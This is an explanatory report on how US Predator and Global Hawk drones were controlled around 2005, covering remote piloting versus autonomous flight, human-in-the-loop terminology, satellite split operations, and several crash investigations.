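# Remotely piloted and autonomous military drones in the mid-2000s, and which decisions stayed with humans

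## Drones and their control around 2005

A military drone is an aircraft that flies with nobody on board. By September 2004 the United States and its allies had flown about twenty types in the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, from models a soldier could launch by hand to jets with the wingspan of a small airliner. People controlled two of the larger, well-known American types, the Predator and the Global Hawk, in nearly opposite ways. The Predator was a slow propeller aircraft that could carry two missiles. A crew flew it by hand over a radio or satellite link from a ground control station, a van or room with flight controls and screens. The Global Hawk was a jet with cameras and radar but no weapons. It followed a plan its operators had loaded beforehand, while they watched and changed the plan when necessary.

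A drone attack involves flying, navigating, searching for a target, recognising it, getting permission, firing and guiding the missile. A person may do some of these tasks while a computer does others, so it is too simple to call remotely piloted drones "human-controlled" and autonomous drones "machine-controlled".

### What counted as a drone

The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030* (2005), the Pentagon's plan for drones, reprints the Defense Department's dictionary definition of an unmanned aerial vehicle as a powered vehicle that carries no human operator, gets its lift from aerodynamic forces and "can fly autonomously or be piloted remotely". It can be expendable or recoverable, and its payload can be lethal or nonlethal. The definition rules out an operator on board but does not require anyone to steer from elsewhere. It covers both the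 Predator and the Global Hawk, so the word "unmanned" alone does not specify who or what makes any particular decision.

Like a drone, a cruise missile has an engine, relies on aerodynamic lift and carries no crew. The dictionary excludes cruise missiles by name, along with ballistic vehicles and artillery projectiles, but gives no reason. The Office of the Secretary of Defense distinguished drones from cruise missiles in two ways. First, a drone is equipped and intended to be recovered at the end of its flight, and a cruise missile is not. Second, a cruise missile's warhead is built into its airframe, while a drone's munitions are not. The Predator counts as a drone on both grounds because it lands on a runway and carries its missiles under its wings.

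The first test does not quite fit the dictionary, which allows a drone to be "expendable". Long Gun, a project of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, was also hard to classify by this test, because its designers planned an armed missile that would search an area for targets and could return to base on command if it found none. More important for this report, neither test depends on how much the machine decides. A computer steers both a cruise missile along a stored route to a building and a Global Hawk along a stored route home, yet only the Global Hawk counts as a drone.

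In 2005, Pentagon planners were starting to replace the term "unmanned aerial vehicle" (UAV) with "unmanned aircraft system" (UAS), because the aircraft was only one part of what they had to buy and run. Dyke Weatherington, deputy head of the Pentagon's drone planning task force, told Rhem in *Unmanned aircraft capabilities expanding in war on terrorism* that a UAV alone could only "sit on the ramp and provide shade". A working system also needed sensors, communications, command and control, and trained operators, so the new term included people even when the aircraft steered itself.

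### The two aircraft

General Atomics built the Predator, which began flying surveillance missions over the Balkans in 1995. In 2001 the Air Force showed that the Predator could fire the Hellfire, a small laser-guided missile, and in 2002 it therefore changed the aircraft's designation from RQ-1 to MQ-1 ("R" for reconnaissance, "M" for multiple missions). According to the U.S. Air Force fact sheet *RQ-/MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, the armed version's main job was to attack and to carry out armed reconnaissance against "critical, perishable targets", those that might soon be gone. A complete system comprised four aircraft, a ground control station, a satellite link and about 82 people, enough for operations around the clock.

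Northrop Grumman's Global Hawk (RQ-4) first flew in 1998. It flew far above the weather that troubled the Predator on station, and its radar worked through cloud. It could photograph about 40,000 square nautical miles in a day, an area that the U.S. Air Force fact sheet *Global Hawk* (April 2003) compares to Illinois. Fuel made up more than half of its take-off weight.

The figures below come from the Office of the Secretary of Defense and describe the models in service in early 2005.

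| | Predator (MQ-1) | Global Hawk (RQ-4A) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 26.7 ft (8.1 m) | 44.4 ft (13.5 m) |
| Wingspan | 48.7 ft (14.8 m) | 116.2 ft (35.4 m) |
| Gross weight | 2,250 lb (1,020 kg) | 26,750 lb (12,130 kg) |
| Payload | 450 lb (204 kg) | 1,950 lb (885 kg) |
| Ceiling | 25,000 ft (7,600 m) | 65,000 ft (19,800 m) |
| Loitering speed | 70 knots (130 km/h) | 340 knots (630 km/h) |
| Endurance | Over 24 hours; 14 with loads under the wings | 32 hours |
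| Job | Watching, finding and attacking targets | Imaging wide areas |
| Weapons | Hellfire missiles | None |

The Air Force fact sheet lists a slightly longer endurance for the Global Hawk, 35 hours. By either figure, both aircraft could stay up for longer than one person could usefully watch a screen, and crews on the ground could change shifts during a flight.

The Predator had been going to war for almost ten years before it was officially considered ready for regular use. Air Combat Command's *Predator reaches IOC* (2005) reports that Lieutenant General William Fraser declared on 1 March 2005 that the MQ-1 had reached this stage, called "initial operating capability". It had to meet eleven requirements, which covered such things as training, maintenance and spare parts. The declaration came so late because there were real doubts about the aircraft. In 2001 the Pentagon's own test office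 had judged the Predator system "not operationally effective or suitable", according to Haulman's *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Combat, 1991-2003* (2003), and by early 2002 more than a third of the 65 Predators built had crashed.

The Global Hawk was still in engineering development, and the Air Force expected the imagery version to reach the same milestone in fiscal year 2006. Commanders had already used it in the Afghan campaign, where it had flown more than 50 missions and 1,000 combat hours by April 2003. The Air Force had received twelve by early 2005 and planned a production fleet of 51.

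### How much the armed forces flew them

By September 2004, coalition drones of all types had flown more than 100,000 hours in support of the campaigns in Afghanistan and Iraq. The MQ-1 fleet reached 100,000 flight hours that October, but this total counts all the fleet's flights since the aircraft first flew, including those outside the two wars. The Office of the Secretary of Defense reports both figures.

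Use of the Predator then climbed quickly. *Predator achieves milestone in Global War on Terrorism* (McGee, 2005) reports a record 4,700 flying hours in July 2005 and more than 103,000 combat hours since September 2001. Demand still far exceeded supply. Lieutenant Colonel M. E. Bannon of the 15th Reconnaissance Squadron, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, said that requests exceeded 300 hours of video a day and that his side could provide about 110.

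Large drones were a minority of the aircraft, though. At the height of the invasion of Iraq in April 2003, American forces had 70 drones of five larger types deployed forward, and about as many small ones. By August 2005 Weatherington put the number of small systems in Iraq and Afghanistan at more than 1,000. The Pentagon had about 250 larger drones and expected to have 1,400 by 2015. It had spent some $3 billion on drones in the 1990s and was on course to spend more than $2 billion in fiscal 2005 alone.

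### Two substitutes for a pilot on board

A drone has no pilot on board to see where it is going, decide what to do and move the controls. Engineers had two ways to make up for the pilot's absence. One is a data link, which sends camera pictures and instrument readings down to a person and sends that person's commands back up. The other is an onboard computer, which compares the aircraft's instrument readings with a stored plan and moves the controls itself.

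The Office of the Secretary of Defense described remote piloting and autonomy as the two basic approaches to unmanned flight, citing the MQ-1 as an example of the first and the RQ-4 as an example of the second. It added that every drone then in use relied on both to some degree. The RQ-4 Global Hawk could taxi, take off, fly its mission, return and land without a person at the controls, but its operators still needed a link to monitor it, send it changes and receive its pictures.

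In 2005, drones usually sent almost everything their sensors picked up to the ground, where people interpreted it and decided what to do next. So the Global Hawk's computer took over much of the pilot's work but rather little of the intelligence analyst's.

Engineers had solved the basic problems of automatic stabilisation, remote control and self-navigation by the 1950s, and in 1989 a DARPA aircraft, the Condor, flew from take-off to landing without human intervention. Remote control and autonomous flight each had their own weaknesses. Radio links failed in bad weather, when electronics broke down or when an enemy jammed them, although in Afghanistan and Iraq the interference came more often from friendly transmitters than from hostile ones. A shortage of radio frequencies often kept a unit from flying more than one of its drones at a time.

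A computer avoids some of these problems because it can keep the aircraft on course without a steady stream of commands. In 2005, however, it could not replace a pilot's judgement. The Pentagon's planners said that existing processors let some drones fly entire missions with little or no human help, but that replacing what a pilot gains from training and experience would take machines with something like human speed, memory and adaptability.

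### The kill chain

American officers divide an attack into six steps, called the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. For example, Haulman writes that early in the Iraq war, on 22 March 2003, a Predator found a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun site in southern Iraq and destroyed it with one Hellfire missile.

In an attack of this kind, someone first notices a possible gun site, on the drone's video or from another source (find). The crew or its analysts establish exactly where and what it is (fix), and keep it in view in case it moves (track). Someone then chooses a weapon, checks the attack against the orders in force and obtains permission (target). The crew fires the missile (engage), and afterwards people study the pictures to see whether the site is out of action (assess). Most of the decisions that could go badly wrong, such as mistaking a civilian vehicle for a military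 one, come before the shot.

A single aircraft does not have to carry out all six steps in the chain. Over Serbia in 1999, unarmed Predators spotted tanks and troop formations, which sometimes moved away before manned aircraft could strike them. Haulman explains that this delay encouraged the Air Force to put missiles on the Predator. In Afghanistan and Iraq, both the Predator and the Global Hawk also sent pictures directly to gunships, fighters and bombers, whose crews did the shooting. An unarmed drone could therefore contribute a good deal to a killing. Arming the drone could shorten the chain without transferring any decision from a person to a machine.

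### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on automation often describe the human role in terms of a "loop", the repeating cycle in which a system takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) explains the three usual phrases in general terms. "In the loop" means that a human is directly involved in a process, "on the loop" that a human oversees an otherwise automated process, and "out of the loop" that no human is present in it. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) applies the phrases to weapons. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon can do both by itself, but a human operator can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon does both without human input.

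The three levels of human control differ in what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the step does not take place. With a human on the loop, it goes ahead unless the person stops it. With the human out of the loop, it goes ahead and the person has no chance to intervene.

The line between weapons with a human "on the loop" and those with a human "out of the loop" is less firm than the phrases suggest, because a supervisor with half a second to react has no practical chance to veto an attack. Human Rights Watch (2013) therefore uses "fully autonomous weapons" for both out-of-the-loop weapons and those with too little human supervision to be meaningful. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on the subject uses a different boundary, and its category of "autonomous weapon system" includes weapons under human supervision.

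These definitions came several years after the aircraft, and they treat selecting a target and attacking it together. Around 2005 the same words could mean something else. When the Office of the Secretary of Defense classified the Predator as "pilot-in-the-loop", it was describing how the aircraft flew, and the term would have applied equally to an unarmed Predator.

Whether operators were in the loop or on the loop has to be judged separately for each function. A Global Hawk coming in to land would do so even if its operators did nothing, so they were on the loop for landing. The question did not arise for firing because the aircraft carried no weapons. If engineers had added a missile and put the only trigger in the ground station, the aircraft would still have landed itself, but it could not have fired until somebody pulled the trigger. Its ability to land itself would therefore not be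 evidence of who controlled the weapon.

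## How a crew flew the Predator by satellite

During the Iraq war, two crews on different continents often shared a single Predator flight. A crew at an airfield near the fighting handled take-off and landing, and a crew at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada flew the aircraft in between. The Air Force called this remote split operations.

In the 1990s the Air Force planned to keep the aircraft, the ground control station and all the staff together at the base where the aircraft took off, according to Air Combat Command's *Operations*. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *UAS Roadmap 2005* says the Air Force still ran a complete control station in the region during the Afghan campaign, and used split operations to fly an extra aircraft. In the Iraq war, crews at two forward airfields launched Predators and then handed them over to Nellis.

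### Launch and handover

A launch crew consisted of a pilot and a sensor operator, who worked the cameras. McCann's *It takes a team to fly a Predator* describes one such crew in a later campaign, the war against Islamic State. They checked the aircraft on the flight line, went to the control station, ran through their checklists and took off. The pilot watched the engine readings and the data links, while the sensor operator watched the camera turret and handled the checklists.

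The pilot flew the take-off by hand from a control station, which sent each movement of the controls to the aircraft over a direct radio link. This kind of link works only when nothing, including the curve of the earth, blocks the path between the aircraft and the ground antenna. Air Combat Command's *Communication Integration and Interoperability* gives its range as about 100 nautical miles (185 km). The launch crew's cut-down control station had no satellite equipment, so the Predator had to stay within that range until the Nevada crew had control.

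In the original design, one satellite beam about 1,500 nautical miles (2,800 km) across had to cover both the Predator and the ground terminal communicating with it, so a dish in Nevada could not serve an aircraft over Iraq. Instead, the crew's commands travelled from Nevada partly over the Defense Department's ground network and partly by satellite, and the video came back the same way. The Pentagon's own satellites could not carry so much imagery, so it leased much of the capacity from private companies, which could refuse to lease it.

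### Hours on station

Once the Predator was in the air, the pilot could connect the autopilot to the navigation system and select waypoints (points on the map), and the aircraft steered itself from one to the next. The flight was automatic only in the sense that the computer held a course that a person had chosen and could change at any moment. Christopher Bowie and Michael Isherwood, analysts at the aircraft maker Northrop Grumman, write in *The Unmanned Tipping Point*, an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, that the Predator rated only level two on the Air Force's nine-level scale of autonomy. They put the Global Hawk, whose operators sent corrections from a mission management console, at level four.

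The pilot usually patrolled an area that others had chosen. Under the concept of operations, planners at the air operations centre, the headquarters that ran the air campaign, chose it by ranking requests for coverage and checking that the aircraft could survive there and stay in contact. During the flight, officers who assigned tasks reached the crew through secure internet chat rooms. The crew of an armed Predator could fire a missile after someone with the authority had approved it.

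Distance made some of this coordination awkward. Radio contact between Nellis and the air controllers in the war zone was poor, so Predator liaison officers at the operations centre had to keep the aircraft clear of other traffic and help arrange attacks, sometimes by giving the crew a telephone number. Launch crews had few secure communications at their airfields, so they coordinated many missions in code words over open radio.

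Intelligence staff did a different job from the crew. In the 1990s plan, an imagery analyst prepared the pictures and sent them on. By the time of the Iraq war, the system fed live video to the military's intelligence centres, where staff studied it. A broadcast service could also send it to a practically unlimited number of other viewers. Saved video was harder to share, because staff could not e-mail a clip longer than five minutes until the Air Force developed a way to capture and archive the recordings.

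By 2009 the standard American team for one patrol had three people in the United States and the landing crew overseas, according to SatNews (2009). Italy's air force staffed its unarmed Predator Bs, a larger model, in a similar way, with flight crews that typically included a mission monitor, a pilot and a sensor operator. Defense One's *What goes into a Predator prowl over a war zone* (2011) reports that a 12-hour mission could need up to three of these crews.

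By March 2005, American crews in the United States had worked a four-hour duty cycle for nearly two years. A 24-hour flight would take six turns at the controls. The pilot's course lasted 13 weeks and included 38 flight hours, and the sensor operator's lasted 14 weeks and included 37.5. The courses were short because the students were not learning to fly from scratch. According to Aviation Today's *Input/Output Learning from UAV Mishaps* (2005), the Air Force put trained pilots in charge of its large drones, while the other services mostly used enlisted personnel who were not pilots.

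Even with enough crews, the shortage of radio frequencies limited how many aircraft could fly at once. The Air Force still controlled four Predators at once for seven days during the Iraq campaign, until bad weather forced the first cancellation.

### Why a local crew had to land it

Satellite control came with a delay, which SatNews put at two seconds and gave as a reason for stationing take-off and landing crews near the front. About half a second of that is unavoidable because communications satellites of this kind orbit about 36,000 km up. A picture takes roughly a quarter of a second to go from the aircraft to the satellite and down to the ground, and the pilot's command takes as long to go back. The equipment and the ground network would have to account for the rest.

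A two-second delay matters little when an aircraft is cruising on autopilot at 15,000 feet, but a great deal when it is just above a runway. At 70 knots, its loitering speed, a Predator covers about 72 metres in that time. If a gust drops one wing, the pilot sees it late, corrects, sees no effect yet, and is tempted to correct again. By the time both corrections have reached the aircraft, it may be rolling too far the other way. The Predator's low weight added to the problem. A pilot whom McCann interviewed called the aircraft very susceptible to crosswinds and difficult to land smoothly.

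Because of the delay in the satellite link, planners in the 1990s limited satellite control to flying to and from the area of interest. By 2003, crews in Nevada were flying whole patrols by satellite, presumably because the autopilot did most of the steering. At the end of a mission, they flew the Predator back to the airspace near its base, where the local crew took control through the direct link and landed it by hand.

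The delay made a local crew necessary only because a person was flying the landing. The Global Hawk landed itself, so its operators did not have to react to each gust. General Atomics later gave the MQ-9B, a new version of the Predator B, the same ability. AINonline's *GA-ASI Demonstrates Satcom Launch and Recovery* (2018) describes a test in which a crew in California taxied an MQ-9B at an airfield in Arizona, about 300 miles away, and started six automatic take-offs and landings using only the satellite link. GA-ASI (2018), the General Atomics company that built the aircraft, said this would remove the need for a flight crew at the aircraft's base. At the time, crews were still launching and landing the older MQ-9A by hand.

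### When the link failed

Bowie and Isherwood write in Air & Space Forces Magazine that a Predator that lost its link would either circle or head back towards its base until the crew regained contact or the fuel ran out.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, later described the routine on the Predator B in detail. According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), the crew loaded a heading, an altitude and a route before each flight, and could change them in the air. If the link failed, the aircraft went through these steps:

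1. It turned to the stored heading, went to full power and climbed for 51 seconds at 105 knots. It skipped this step if it was already above the stored altitude or within 200 feet of it.
2. The computer created a waypoint 2.5 nautical miles away on the stored heading, at the stored altitude, and the aircraft flew towards it.
3. When it reached that point and altitude, or after 30 minutes if that came sooner, it followed the rest of the stored route.
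4. If nobody restored the link, it kept flying the route until it ran out of fuel and crashed. It could not land itself.

The NTSB calls this flying "autonomously". Under this report's stricter definition it was automatic, because people had chosen every heading, altitude and turning point in advance and the aircraft could not choose others.

### The crash near Nogales

The NTSB studied this routine because a Predator B had crashed in southern Arizona on 25 April 2006. It was the first unmanned aircraft accident the agency had investigated (NTSB 2007). The aircraft belonged to U.S. Customs and Border Protection, which used it to watch the Mexican border, and General Atomics supplied the pilots. They flew it from an Arizona airfield over a direct radio link, with only a limited satellite backup, so the two-second delay did not contribute to the crash.

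The control station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from one, and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the other. Each had a lever whose function depended on which console was flying the aircraft. On the console in control, pushing the lever forward let fuel into the engine, the middle position cut the fuel off, and pulling it back turned the propeller blades edge-on to the wind. On the other console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris, and the operator usually left it in the middle, which locked the iris. If the pilot switched control to the camera console while its lever was in the middle, the engine would stop.

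Pilots sometimes had to make that move because the consoles kept freezing. A log in the station listed 16 lockups since the previous December, including two just before this flight. A technician swapped the main processor cards between the consoles, which allowed the aircraft to take off almost two hours late.

The pilot's console froze again in the early hours. The checklist required him to match the levers before switching consoles and to have a pilot at each console during the switch. He did neither, and later told investigators that he had been in a hurry. The station's recorders captured the next two minutes.

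| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control passed to the camera console |
| 03:32:58 | The lever there was in the fuel cut-off position |
| 03:33:01 | An engine-out warning appeared on a lower screen |
| 03:33:15 | The camera picture disappeared |
| 03:33:48 | A speed warning appeared, and the nose pitched up and then down |
| 03:34:11 | The aircraft began a left turn |
| 03:35:03 | The station lost all data and video |
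| About 03:50 | The aircraft hit the ground |

The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The upper screen on the camera console did not show engine data, because camera operators had no use for it. Every fault triggered the same alarm tone, and the technician who heard it thought the backup satellite link had been lost. The pilot wrongly concluded that this console had frozen too. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the border agency, he should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognised the failure.

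Instead he decided to force the aircraft into its lost-link routine, so the technician switched off the ground transmitter. They expected the aircraft to climb to 15,000 feet and follow its stored route until they could regain contact. Without engine power it could not climb, but flight data and radar tracks show that it started the route anyway, gliding.

The aircraft was now running on its battery, and it automatically shut down equipment to save power, including the backup satellite link and the transponder, which reports an aircraft's identity and height to air traffic controllers. The automatic ignition system could not work without the satellite link. The aircraft sank out of the ground antenna's line of sight, and further attempts to contact it failed. About 15 minutes after the station lost contact, the aircraft hit a desert hillside within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

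The aircraft's actions on its own depended on what people had set beforehand. A pilot had entered a lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet at the start of the mission, and nobody raised it when the aircraft moved on to its patrol area, where its reserved airspace began at 14,000 feet. Even with a working engine, the aircraft could have flown below that airspace whenever it lost its link. The computer normally restarted a stopped engine, but only if the lever was in its normal range. With the lever at cut-off, the computer treated the shutdown as a command and had no program for reopening the fuel valve. A contractor had placed the stored route's waypoints using a public satellite-image website, where some pictures were up to three years old, and nobody had made any other check that the waypoints avoided populated areas.

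The NTSB found that the probable causes were the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor from the control station. The pilot had 519 hours on the original Predator but only 27 on the Predator B. The agency had allowed him to fly it only with an instructor in the room, but the instructor was in a building across the ramp. The NTSB listed the unresolved lockups, the manufacturer's maintenance and the agency's weak supervision as contributing factors. In *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, Carrigan, Long and colleagues trace the accident to the failed displays and the failed transfer of control, and argue that the NTSB did not examine many underlying errors.

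The console's design was probably to blame as well as the pilot, because another crew had made the same mistake with the same kind of controls. In July 2004, the operators of a very similar aircraft, a U.S. Coast Guard Altair, cut off the fuel when they switched positions, and the engine shut down. That crew managed to restart it.

The original Predator's console had no such lever, so its crews could not have made exactly this mistake, but they did transfer control at least twice on every split flight. *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006), dated the same month as the crash, treated transfers between control stations as one of three main flight-control problems on drones.

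### Human error on the Predator and other drones

An earlier study, *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), compared types of drone using accident records from the Army, Navy and Air Force. Williams, a researcher at the Federal Aviation Administration, sorted the accidents into human factors, maintenance, aircraft faults and unknown causes, and could put one accident into several categories. A post on a personal blog, *Weather Avoidance Sensor Systems for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Barnes, 2015), reports that Williams found human factors in at least a third of drone losses overall and in 67 percent of Predator losses, the highest share for any type. These percentages are second-hand and need some caution.

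An Air Force study gives a different picture of the early years. FlightGlobal reports that Nullmeyer, Herz and Leonik attributed 12 of 15 Predator mishaps between 1997 and 2003 to mechanical faults. For 2004 to 2006, they found human factors behind 12 of the 15 crashes that did more than $1 million of damage. Williams published in December 2004, so most of his Predator cases probably came from the earlier period. The two studies can both be right, because an engine failure that the pilot then handled badly could count under two of Williams's headings, and the researchers may not have used the same accidents. With only 15 cases in each period, reclassifying three or four would change the percentages a good deal.

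The early Predator had a far lower accident rate than two other military drones, but a far higher one than fighter aircraft. Bowie and Isherwood give a loss rate of 43 per 100,000 flight hours for its first six years. Over the same number of hours, the Army's Hunter had 255 mishaps before 1996, the Navy's Pioneer had 363 crashes early in its career, and fighters had two or three accidents. A high share of human error does not imply a high accident rate, because as engineers fix mechanical faults, human error makes up a larger share of the remaining accidents even if crews fly no worse. That may explain part of the shift after 2003, since the Air Force researchers also found that the Predator's annual mishap rate had fallen from its peak.

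Crews of different drones were prone to different mistakes. The Hunter and the Pioneer were flown by an external pilot, who stood outside and watched the aircraft. When it flew towards him, its left was on his right, and Williams listed this confusing relation between the controls and the aircraft's movement as another of his three problems. The Predator's pilot sat indoors and depended on screens. Aviation Today linked some Air Force mishaps to instruments, poor sensory feedback and automation, which could leave an operator concentrating on one thing and missing everything else.

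The control station and the hand-flown landings are likelier explanations for the Predator's record than inexperience in the air, since the Air Force used trained pilots and the other services mostly did not. But none of these figures separates the effects of the station and the landings from those of other factors.

Pentagon planners thought that more automation would reduce such losses. The *UAS Roadmap 2005* pointed to the Global Hawk and argued that engineers could correct its software after each accident to prevent the same failure from recurring. It conceded that software would introduce its own errors. Automation was also the remaining category in Williams's account of flight-control problems.

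## How the Global Hawk flew itself under supervision

The Global Hawk's operators had no joystick, throttle or pedals, and the aircraft had no forward-facing camera. Discover's *Flying Blind*, written a few months after the aircraft's first combat flights, describes how Lieutenant Colonel Michael Guidry helped to test it at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Once the computers had their mission plan, he clicked a take-off button with a mouse, "and off it goes". Two onboard computers then flew and landed the aircraft. Guidry called it the first completely "man-out-of-the-loop airplane".

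His phrase is accurate about the controls but misleading about the mission, because people had decided before take-off where the aircraft would go, what it would photograph and what it would do if something broke. They could also change the route and targets in flight.

### Writing the plan

A mission plan consisted of a route, sometimes with hundreds of waypoints, and a list of places to photograph. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Send in the Global Hawk*, planners also specified which sensor would take each picture and at what resolution. The military called following such a plan "flying the black line".

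The aircraft also carried stored responses to failures. Depending on how serious a fault was and how far the mission had got, the computers might hold the aircraft in a circling pattern while operators worked out what to do, send it home to land, or begin an emergency landing. Some responses had a backup in case the first was impossible, and the instructions continued after touchdown and included the taxi route. The Global Hawk's planners had to make these decisions in advance, without a pilot on board to make them as faults arose.

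*Innovative Development* (Drezner and Leonard, 2002), the research institute RAND's study of the flight tests, reports that mission planning took "weeks or months from start to finish". Flights were very long, and every hour needed instructions. The Air Force's standard planning system could not easily handle such long missions with so many waypoints. During the busiest period, test staff were planning five or more missions at once.

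The manufacturers knew when they bid that a planning system fit for regular operations would cost much more. The programme's managers chose not to pay for it, because their job was to show that the aircraft was useful, and nobody had defined "useful" to include flying at short notice. The planning times of weeks or months therefore come from a test programme that ended in 2000 and used an inadequate planning tool, and they do not show how long planning for a self-flying aircraft has to take.

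### From take-off to landing

Two ground stations supervised each flight in turn. The launch and recovery element was a small container beside the runway, where two operators and a mission director supervised the taxi, take-off and first part of the climb. The mission control element, a windowless container 24 feet long, took over during the climb. Its crew supervised the aircraft and its sensors for the rest of the mission, then sent it back towards the airfield, where the launch element took over for the descent and landing.

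The Predator's crews divided their flights in a similar way because of the satellite delay, but the delay hardly mattered to the Global Hawk, which landed itself. Its launch element was there to supply more accurate navigation through differential GPS, in which a receiver at a known position measures the error in the satellite signals and sends the aircraft a correction. According to Discover, the aircraft could land on any runway to within 50 feet using its own satellite receivers, and could follow a path to within inches at an airfield with the right antenna.

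Screens in the mission control element showed the aircraft's position on a map, along with its altitude, speed and throttle setting. The crew could change its heading or altitude with a mouse click, or send it a whole new plan. In his talk *Next Generation UAS*, Moulton, an officer who flew the aircraft for almost five years, says crews called their flying hours "mouse-time". He once sat down to launch a mission and found that somebody had changed the computer password. The crew spent 30 minutes finding the new one. He explains that a locked screen would not make the aircraft turn upside down, but the crew needed to see what it was doing.

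In DVIDS's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Proving Their Worth Over Afghanistan*, Dyke Weatherington of the Pentagon's drone task force explained that people programmed the Global Hawk and told it where to go, and the onboard computer controlled it in flight. If wind pushed the aircraft off its route, the computer calculated how to get back without a steering command from the ground. But if a convoy appeared ten miles to one side, the computer had no instruction to go and look at it. The aircraft flew and landed autonomously, but it followed preset instructions on where to go and what to photograph. Even in an emergency, the computer could only select from responses that people had already written.

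According to the U.S. Air Force fact sheet, operators could change both the navigation and the sensor plans throughout the flight. This put them on the loop, so Guidry's term "man-out-of-the-loop" was too strong while the data link worked.

The computer could also apply a sensible rule in a situation that its programmers had not imagined. The Global Hawk was supposed to abandon a landing and go around if its measurements fell outside certain limits. Moulton recounts a test at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where a large ditch lay just before the runway. The altimeters measured height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, so they registered a sudden change as the aircraft crossed the ditch, and the computer treated this as a dangerous change in the rate of descent. The aircraft went around three times. The crew finally left it on a different set of landing rules, to see whether it would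 ignore the limits, and it landed.

Crews had to understand such rules to supervise the aircraft properly. Air Combat Command investigators found that the two pilots responsible for a landing at Grand Forks, North Dakota, in August 2021 did not know how the aircraft's missed-approach logic worked. The aircraft flew over the base and crashed in a field 6.8 miles beyond the runway. The investigators blamed the pilot's choice of commands and the instructor's failure to correct him.

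### When the link or the engine failed

When the Global Hawk lost its link, it followed its stored instructions. Unlike the Predator, it could also land without a crew's help, so a lost link did not have to end in a crash when the fuel ran out. But the crew could no longer see or influence what it was doing. Moulton describes these periods as some of his most harrowing moments. Once, his crew telephoned foreign air traffic controllers to ask whether they could see a Global Hawk on their radar.

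The stored instructions could not guarantee a safe return. In August 2011 a controller in California lost every link to a Global Hawk that was relaying communications over Afghanistan. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the aircraft flew on until ordinary turbulence put it out of control and it fell from 51,000 feet. Investigators could not find a clear cause, so the crash does not prove that the lost-link routine failed.

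An engine failure was more urgent, because the Global Hawk had only one engine. On 10 July 2002, a Global Hawk lost engine power during a mission in the Afghan campaign. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Officials release Global Hawk accident report* (2002), a single fuel nozzle had stuck in its high-flow position and eventually wrecked the engine, and the aircraft crashed while attempting an emergency landing. Nobody was hurt.

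Robert Ettinger, who managed flight testing for the manufacturer Northrop Grumman, told Smithsonian magazine that the aircraft was gliding towards what looked like a flat, clear area in Pakistan, but that a 100-foot sand dune stood where the maps showed nothing. The dune appears only in Ettinger's account, not in the Air Force's summary. If he was right, the landing failed because the maps omitted the dune. A pilot on board might have seen it and steered around it, at least in daylight, but the Global Hawk had no forward view.

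Whether a Global Hawk could reach a suitable runway also depended on planning. Everstine (2020) reports in *Oil Leak, Improper Mission Planning Caused 2018 RQ-4 Crash* that an oil leak stopped another Global Hawk's engine in June 2018, and that the aircraft came down in the sea because its crews had not properly planned which airfields it could divert to.

### Three more accidents

The first Global Hawk loss came on 29 March 1999, when officials at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada accidentally triggered an aircraft's flight-termination system. Like many test aircraft, it carried this system so that range officials could bring it down by radio if it became dangerous. The Nellis officials were checking equipment for a coming exercise and transmitted the termination code without knowing that the aircraft was in the air over China Lake, California. It was flying high enough to receive the signal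 from that distance.

According to Time's *The Pentagon Capers*, the crew of an F-16 flying alongside then saw the Global Hawk roll onto its back at 400 miles per hour and dive into the desert. It had shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its flaps for a spiral. The crash destroyed about $45 million worth of aircraft and sensors, including the programme's only complete sensor set.

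Drezner and Leonard, drawing on the official accident report, write that the aircraft responded exactly as its designers had intended. The fault lay in how the Air Force coordinated radio frequencies between test ranges. They add that no human was in the loop, on board or on the ground, to disregard the command. A pilot on board could certainly have ignored it, but a pilot on the ground may not have been able to, because the signal apparently went straight from the range transmitter to the aircraft. Time reported that the investigation might strengthen Air Force pilots' view that a warplane needed a "man in the loop", meaning someone in the cockpit.

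The second accident happened on the ground at Edwards on 6 December 1999. A temperature problem in its electronics bay had led operators to order a Global Hawk home early, which switched it to its contingency instructions. Heavy air traffic then forced it onto a second contingency plan. It landed safely, but nobody had checked the taxi commands in that plan, which made the aircraft speed up and turn right as if it had just taken off. It ran off the runway and buried its nose in the desert sand. *Eyes Wide Open* (Grant 2003) gives its speed as 178 miles per hour, when it should have been taxiing at about seven.

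Grant and Smithsonian magazine attribute this to a software problem. Drezner and Leonard give a more precise account, drawn from the accident investigation. The planners wrote a bad instruction, their checks missed it, and the aircraft carried it out. The investigators named the slow planning process, the shortage of trained staff and the rapid pace of testing as contributing factors. Flight testing stopped until the following March.

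The third accident had little to do with automation. On 30 December 2001 a Global Hawk was returning early from an Afghan mission because its operators had noticed a fault in an actuator, a device that moves a control surface. According to FlightGlobal, the Air Force found that someone had installed a bolt backwards. The bolt bent a control rod, the aircraft went into a spin as it descended, and its tail broke. Air Force Flight Test Center's *December 30, 2001* places the crash in the United Arab Emirates. Northrop Grumman pointed out that this aircraft was a hand-built demonstrator and did not represent the production model.

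By the end of July 2002, three of the first five Global Hawks had been lost and a fourth had needed major repairs. Mechanical faults started two of the four accidents, and human mistakes in coordination and planning caused the others. The accident findings do not describe a computer departing from its instructions in any of them. Moulton similarly says that he never saw the aircraft make a mistake and that pilots got into trouble when they overrode it. But the aircraft would also follow a wrong instruction, as it did in 1999, when nobody was in a position to notice the error in time.

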